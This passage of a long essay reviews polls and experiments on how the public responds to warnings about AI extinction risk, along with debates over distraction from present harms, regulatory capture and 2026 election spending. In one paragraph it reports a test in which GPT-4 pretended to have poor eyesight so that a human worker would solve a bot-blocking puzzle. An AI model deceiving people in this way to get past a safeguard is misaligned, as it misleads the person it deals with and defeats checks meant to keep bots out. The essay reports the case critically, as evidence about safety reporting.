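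In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Forty people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but advocates should take it seriously because opponents will usually supply the counterarguments at a hearing or in a newspaper.

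The argument from expert opinion did worst, yet campaigners such as ControlAI open their briefings with eminent signatories. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the substantial chance experts put on human extinction, but participants had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11. One reader suggested that the argument did badly because many participants would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. ControlAI's list of names includes no number, so it may not have this problem. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, which fits the polls on misuse.

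A full article can have a clearer effect. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the risks raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the highest rating on a 7-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group, or roughly 27 people against 6. Readers found this article less credible than the other two, which reduced its effect.

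Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is very strong, since the data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not. The evidence for the second is weaker, partly because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about people losing control of AI, the subject closest to the advocates' argument.

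The main part of that experiment tested the common complaint that describing a program as if it thinks and decides misleads the public and feeds exaggerated fears. Hou and her colleagues gave 718 other people neutral articles about AI, half of them edited to include such language and half to avoid it. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views. Repeated exposure over years might have an effect that one sitting does not, but advocates who want to change minds should probably worry more about content than about this kind of wording.

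### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event.

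Beforehand, the median answer put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 40 and 60 percent, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. Afterwards it was between 60 and 80 percent. The shift looks large partly because people had to choose from broad bands. The average rose only from about 51 to 57 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

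The same people answered the same question twice, so the survey is good evidence that something about the evening changed some answers, but much weaker evidence that the arguments did. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Nobody asked them again a month later, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey. People who think the idea is absurd seldom attend talks about it. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, so the results may leave out many who were bored or unconvinced.

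The arguments moved newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to establish that. The result for newcomers is more solid, but these were people curious enough to come, so it cannot be used to predict how a legislator who agreed to a meeting out of politeness would react.

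### When a real incident replaced the warnings

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not give the number of participants or name the funder.

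The researchers expected people to accept a warning about catastrophe more readily from someone who had first acknowledged their present worries. Their script therefore began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then turned to future dangers and the rules that might prevent them. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

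The full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became public before the second round, which was held on 13 and 20 August. The researchers replaced the three company heads in the script with the story of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like speculation or scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

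The new script also acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. These references gave them a familiar way to think about a real event, although advocates often try to avoid such comparisons because they invite ridicule.

Other changes to the script make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the incident. In July, participants rejected the claim that AI makes people dumber because those who used it did not feel dumber. The August script instead called AI "dehumanizing", which participants liked much better. Listeners who agree with one part of a speech may be more receptive to the rest. Engagious also gives no scores and describes the effect only as "sizable".

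Still, the finding is plausible. Listeners need much less trust to accept a company's admission of a break-in than to accept a warning from its head, who has a product to sell.

Engagious found in the first round that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
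- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

This matters more for legislation than the change in belief does. An advocate who wants a law on incident reporting may not need to convince anyone that AI could end civilisation. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Liberals liked the rules but doubted that companies would obey them or that government would enforce them competently. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

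Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. Some conservative men themselves raised a stronger argument against regulation, that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

### Where AI ranks among other worries

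In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters on the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, while 96 percent of Soares's audience did after the talk. Agreeing with the statement is easy because it doesn't require giving up another priority.

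People give AI much less priority when they have to choose between issues than when they rate each one separately. For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked Americans in March to pick the most important issues from a list. AI came 30th out of 40, although it was rising faster than any other issue. An October AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Some of the difference may come from the events of the summer, but much of it probably comes from the method, because a person who rates issues one at a time can call all of them very important.

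Internet searches also suggest that people seldom think about extinction unprompted. Trippenbach and his co-authors report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches follow the news, so they are a poor measure of lasting concern, but they are consistent with the rankings.

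Pollsters can also choose which answer to emphasise. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research, 69 percent thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, but 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent pessimistic. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of leading with a "science-fiction hypothetical" and burying the more balanced result. The questions differ, and a person can welcome better AI while fearing superintelligence. The superintelligence result is relevant to a bill on that subject, but it would mislead a legislator considering a bill on AI in general.

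ITIF has a stronger objection to a political advertisement that Blue Rose tested in the same survey, which claimed that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis. Such a test can show how persuasive a frightening number is, but a politician who wants to be accurate learns little from it.

### Support for rules

Most Americans want the government to regulate advanced AI, and this holds across many question wordings. How far they want regulation to go depends heavily on the question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Most of its policy questions made people choose between two approaches.

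| What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI? | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? | 63% to 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models? | 65% to 22% |
| Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
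| Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree, 6% disagree |

Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative offered to voters was safety standards rather than no regulation. The ban would have covered any AI more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. In the same survey, 82 percent accepted a similar statement, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The statement was less strict than the ban, but it also came without an alternative or any mention of what people would give up. A supporter of Sanders and Casar's bill could therefore cite the 82 percent from this survey, and an opponent could cite the 21 percent.

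The off switch is even easier to agree with, because the question left out how it would work, who would control it and what it would cost. The 86 percent support for it is good evidence that voters like the idea of control, but it does not show that they would support a particular scheme for monitoring data centres. The results for mandatory standards are more useful because people had to reject something to choose them. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, although its report reads as a case for regulation.

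Pollsters without an obvious stake in AI policy also find that people prefer moderate restrictions. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In the CBS News survey, most people wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. Opposition is higher when questions are about superintelligence alone. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in an October study opposed companies building it.

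Competition with China seems to matter less to voters than to members of Congress, who raise it more often than any other subject when they discuss AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China. Yet most people in the CBS News survey thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. Voters evidently want both stricter regulation and faster development than China, so a poll that mentions only one will make them look more decided than they are.

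People's views of AI can change much more than their support for regulating it. In May 2024 American researchers ran an experiment with more than 3,000 people. One group read a mock news article about AI's risks, another read one about its benefits, and a control group read only a short definition. The risk article, which covered matters such as jobs, health care and education, worsened people's view of AI's effects by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale but raised their support for federal regulation by only 0.2. The benefits article improved people's view of AI without reducing their support for regulation. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not apply that rule to the control group, so the groups may also have differed in patience.

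Johanna's experiment suggests a reason for the gap. All three of her articles increased support for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences among the three were too small to rule out chance. People who thought regulation would work were more supportive, and the hopeful article made it seem more likely to work. A reader who learns only that the danger is enormous may conclude that no agency could deal with it. Support for a six-month pause in AI development, however, rose most with the fearful article, and people who felt hopeful were less inclined to want a pause.

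The right tone therefore depends on the advocate's goal. Fear seems to help the case for a pause, while a campaign for a regulator also has to persuade people that the regulator would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts could have caused the differences.

British evidence suggests that a policy message needs more than a positive vision to persuade people. *UK Compass* reports that in a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults, 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10 percent preferred voluntary guidelines, but 80 percent did not trust the government to control AI. In a dial test of five policy messages, the most persuasive ones named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages that offered a positive vision without these did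 well while people were listening but badly once they had thought about them.

Arguments that name a culprit also appeal to American voters. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested statements by well-known people on them. One of the two most popular was that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite". Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. Resentment of technology companies may win votes for an AI bill, but legislators cannot use it to work out which rules would prevent a catastrophe.

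### Willingness to act

Trippenbach and his co-authors tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank the messages reliably.

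Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method measures only how messages compare with each other. The messages about existential risk may have made some people more willing to act than no message at all, but without a control group the study could not show this. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that warnings of extinction do not distract people from AI's immediate harms.

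Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. People chose the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about existential risk might also have raised that theme's score, particularly one based on the Hugging Face incident, which had not yet happened.

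People who say a message would make them act may not do so, and none of these researchers counted how many people signed, wrote or called. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which won the test, might therefore produce fewer letters to legislators than its score suggests. In Johanna's experiment, both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk.

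Two of the four people who wrote up the message test work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They describe themselves as part of the AI safety community and take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But the test supports the strategy they recommend, which is to organise people around present harms and then steer the resulting pressure towards broader rules. They acknowledge that such a campaign could stall at narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

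### Why might extinction be a hard message to sell?

Trippenbach and his co-authors offer three psychological explanations for the poor results. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists have evidence for each tendency in other settings. The ranking of the messages was measured, but the authors admit that applying these explanations to AI is "inferential", because nobody has tested whether the tendencies explain reactions to AI risk.

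The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits the evidence poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet they did better than those about existential risk. When the focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to the deaths of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. Johanna's fearful article also made people more willing to learn about the danger. Trippenbach and his co-authors argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction by AI is a difficult case to make because people struggle to picture it, and the fear of death may have little to do with it.

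A poor grasp of exponential growth could explain why some people think superintelligence is far off. If AI agents can handle one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every seven months, they will handle tasks of about 11 hours in two years. Someone who simply adds an hour every seven months will expect about four and a half hours. But many people already feel that AI is moving quickly, and 64 percent in the AP-NORC poll said it was developing too fast. The Engagious groups took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about one incident, without any lesson in exponential growth. There is no evidence yet that correcting this misunderstanding would make warnings about AI risk more persuasive.

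The lack of a personal connection is the most plausible of the three. It fits the success of messages about jobs and children, but not all the details. People over 65 were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs, though most have presumably retired. People without children ranked the children's theme second. Few of the Engagious participants can have had any personal connection to Hugging Face, a company that mainly serves programmers.

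A simpler explanation is that people respond to events they can picture, whether or not the events could happen to them. Trippenbach and his co-authors mention a related tendency, the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Before July 2026, most people's examples of AI escaping control came from films. If this explanation is right, real incidents will persuade people better than forecasts, but may also mislead them about the danger. A vivid break-in at one company could make similar break-ins seem more likely than they are, while a danger without precedent would still get too little attention.

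Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of a message at a time. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* did this with stories matched for length and tone. A similar study could describe the same AI failure as fatal or harmless, as real or imagined, and as happening in the reader's own town or at a distant company. If the fatal version did worse, that would support the idea that people avoid thinking about death. If the real version did better wherever it was set, personal connection would matter less than advocates suppose.

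## Does the argument distract from present harms or serve the companies that make it?

In message tests, Americans respond more strongly to messages about jobs and children than to those about extinction, yet extinction has had its own open letters and Senate forum. Critics argue that this focus draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Many also suspect that company heads talk about extinction because it helps their business. Either complaint could be true or false whether or not the danger is real.

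### The case for people already harmed

The legal scholar Ryan Calo raised the complaint about distraction in a 2017 guide for policymakers to the questions AI raises for law. He thought the strongest argument against dwelling on an AI apocalypse was that it takes time and attention from other problems. A committee that spends a day on superintelligence, for example, cannot spend that day on biased risk scores in the courts. Calo feared that officials would neglect AI's immediate problems and that funders would lose interest in research on its social effects, an outcome he called an "AI Policy Winter", borrowing the term from the information scientist Solon Barocas. He accepted that even a remote chance of disaster deserved some thought, but objected to giving it too large a share of attention.

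In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the paper objected within days. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data to train models, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

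They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for what their products do. They also wanted affected people to have a say, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering violent text.

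Shifted responsibility would be a problem even if legislators had time for a hearing on every present harm, because they could still blame the machine. There is little evidence that this happens, though. In the experiment by Hou and her colleagues, describing AI as if it thinks and decides made little or no difference to readers' views.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and Bender list further harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate labs of publishing poor research that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also write that language models cannot reason. AI's later results in mathematics count against that claim, but the harms they list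 don't depend on it. A program that cannot reason can still lead to a wrongful arrest, as happened to Robert Williams.

Legislators have a strong reason to spend time on these harms because the victims can testify. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

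How much attention catastrophic AI risk deserves depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A single hearing may seem a waste to someone who puts the chance at one in a million and far too little to someone who puts it at 10 percent, even if they agree about opportunity cost. In 2017 Calo thought AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future, and he noted that the people raising the alarm, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, mostly lacked experience in the field. By 2023 others raising it included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

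The two concerns may also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news would probably handle a nuclear crisis or an engineered pandemic badly. If so, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

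### What people thought after reading about extinction

The distraction hypothesis holds that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

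One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

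The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
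| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. The adjusted values allow for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

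Only one of the seven changes is a fall, in perceived impact in May, and it narrowly misses that threshold. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent range for June from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. In response to the study, the Princeton sceptic Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he did not think warnings of catastrophe had distracted the coalitions that influence policy either.

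The experiments could not settle that last point. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give both the highest score, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose. They also read five headlines once, which is very different from following years of news coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the study is evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

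### Committee time, funding and the content of laws

To measure whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, researchers would need to know what policymakers would have done without the warnings. Suppose a committee holds ten days of hearings on AI and spends two on catastrophe, leaving eight for present harms. The warnings reduced the time spent on present harms by two days if the committee would otherwise have given them ten, but increased it by two if the committee would have given them only six.

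The Senate hearings of 2023 look more like the second case, since senators used them mainly to ask about nearer concerns.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds little support for most of them. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper's examples deserve more weight than its conclusion. In one good example, Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar content in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Another is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI and has herself warned about distraction, welcomed the order as comprehensive.

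Funding for work on present harms did not stop either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

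Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches, which found that interest in "algorithmic bias" and in most of the organisations that work on present harms held steady or grew after the burst of news about extinction that spring. A statistical model that relied on strong assumptions suggested that attention to extinction may have slightly reduced interest in copyright, although searches for copyright rose overall. ChatGPT was also making people curious about AI in general, so interest in bias might have grown even faster without the warnings.

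Other cases fit the distraction hypothesis better. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle such harms. The international expert report is a clearer case, because its 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one. A minister who relies on the newer edition will learn less about discrimination, though other experts may fill the gap.

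Some remedies for present harms compete with work on catastrophic risk for staff and money. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing bias from training data may help people now but do little against a superintelligence. A regulator with 20 engineers has to decide how many will work on each problem. Some laws cover both kinds of risk, which makes the choice easier, but the regulator still has to make it.

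The distraction argument can also influence the agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cited limited resources when it approved of governments' move away from existential risk at their 2025 summit in Paris, but added that protective measures will become necessary as general AI approaches. If general AI approaches sooner than governments expect, they will have lost some of their time to prepare.

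### Do warnings sell AI?

In 2023 Calo asked in Undark why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to worry about extinction. He thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere, but suggested two ways companies could benefit. First, dealing with bias, job losses and energy use is expensive, while a response to a speculative danger might consist of white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Second, "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful.

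In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI told this story in its safety report on the model without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The omission made the model look more independent, and more frightening, than it was. This is a good reason to ask for the full record of any such test, though it does not prove that OpenAI left out the details to impress anyone.

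Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the broader accusation that AI executives make present dangers look small by emphasising future ones. Tobacco companies, by contrast, answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and the nuclear industry played down the risk of disaster. AI executives emphasised future dangers in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which has rules on present uses of AI. That September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement and then praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril also notes that no executive who called for a pause in March 2023 actually paused.

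The companies' failure to pause is fair evidence of hypocrisy, although a company that stops alone may fall behind. The rest of the case is weaker. Kayser-Bril shows that the timing suited the companies, but not that they planned it or that it changed von der Leyen's mind. The White House report of October 2016 mentioned that superintelligence might drive humans extinct, which contradicts Kayser-Bril's claim that official documents, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. Bostrom and Critch were also making the argument by then, years before any company was selling a chatbot.

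Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from tobacco. If companies normally gain by playing down risks, an executive who warns of catastrophe takes a chance, because frightened voters may demand stricter rules. This seems to have happened with AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports a November 2026 exit poll in which two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who accuses Dario Amodei of feeding this hostility, and with it the opposition to data centres.

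Warnings that alarm voters could still attract investors or business customers, but Calo and Kayser-Bril offer no data on either. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this growth than the warnings are, and that it also caused the greater interest in extinction risk.

AI companies do not always want their employees to talk about danger. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts could stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that saw such warnings as free advertising would have little reason to restrict them, though it might still want to control who gives them.

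People with less to gain than the executives give the same warnings. Hinton left Google before campaigning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his posts drew 142 million views on X. His resignation shows that he was sincere, but after only four months he may not know much that other researchers don't. The head of Anthropic's alignment research, who still worked there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at over 10 percent within a decade. Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

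Some critics interpret almost anything a company says as self-interest. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, a writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called such statements a way to manufacture public trust. If critics would take either a warning or a reassurance as proof of bad faith, their accusation cannot help anyone decide which companies to believe. The computer scientist Cal Newport does say what would satisfy him. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks companies to stop "doom trolling", explain what their products are good for and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. But a company that fears such damage could not honestly sell its products that way.

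In a reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised, rather than any criticism of their messaging.

### Rules that only a large company can meet

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. A large company can do this by supporting rules that cost every company about the same. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half. The large company may welcome the rule because it removes a competitor.

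On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of arguing that AI is dangerous to serve its own interests. He was responding to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", powerful and unpredictable. Sacks said the company was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

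Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a statement, quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), that AI's effects should be a matter of "policy over politics". The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks is a venture capitalist himself, so nearly everyone in the argument had an interest in its outcome.

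Sacks could point out that Anthropic had opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and was the only major laboratory to support California's SB 53. But SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it applies to frontier developers and most start-ups do not build frontier models. The burden falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Anthropic might still gain if it already did much of what the law requires and its rivals did not, but that is different from shutting out small competitors.

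The charge fits licensing better. Licensing protects companies that already have a licence from newcomers who must wait for one, and developers of open-source models may have no organisation that could apply. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licences in May 2023. Around the same time, as Calo noted, he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. Altman may have had sound objections to the European rules, but legislators should notice when a company supports regulation in general and opposes the version most likely to bind it.

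Sacks says warnings of catastrophic AI risk lead to heavy regulation that crushes start-ups, while Calo says they let companies get lenient rules. Each could be right about a different company or country, but the same warning cannot have both effects in the same place. A critic should therefore name the rule a company wants and show who would be worse off under it.

### Donors and elections

Elon Musk, a major backer of the Future of Life Institute, has business interests in AI. The Musk Foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk helped found OpenAI, left in 2018, signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and went on to run a competing AI company. The pause would have held back OpenAI and given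 a latecomer time to catch up.

That is a reason to be suspicious of Musk's signature, but it does not explain why Bengio signed. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained more broadly of an "AI safety industrial complex" using its influence in California to make law for the whole country. Donors can decide which researchers have jobs and which arguments politicians hear most often, but they do this on both sides of the distraction debate. The Ford and MacArthur foundations support DAIR, where the critics of the pause letter published their reply, and that is not a reason to dismiss wrongful arrests.

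People from the AI industry paid for campaigns on both sides in the 2026 congressional elections. The figures come mainly from an NDTV Profit report published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
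| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a main dispute between such groups is whether a single federal system should override state laws.

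Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the campaign against him that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million.

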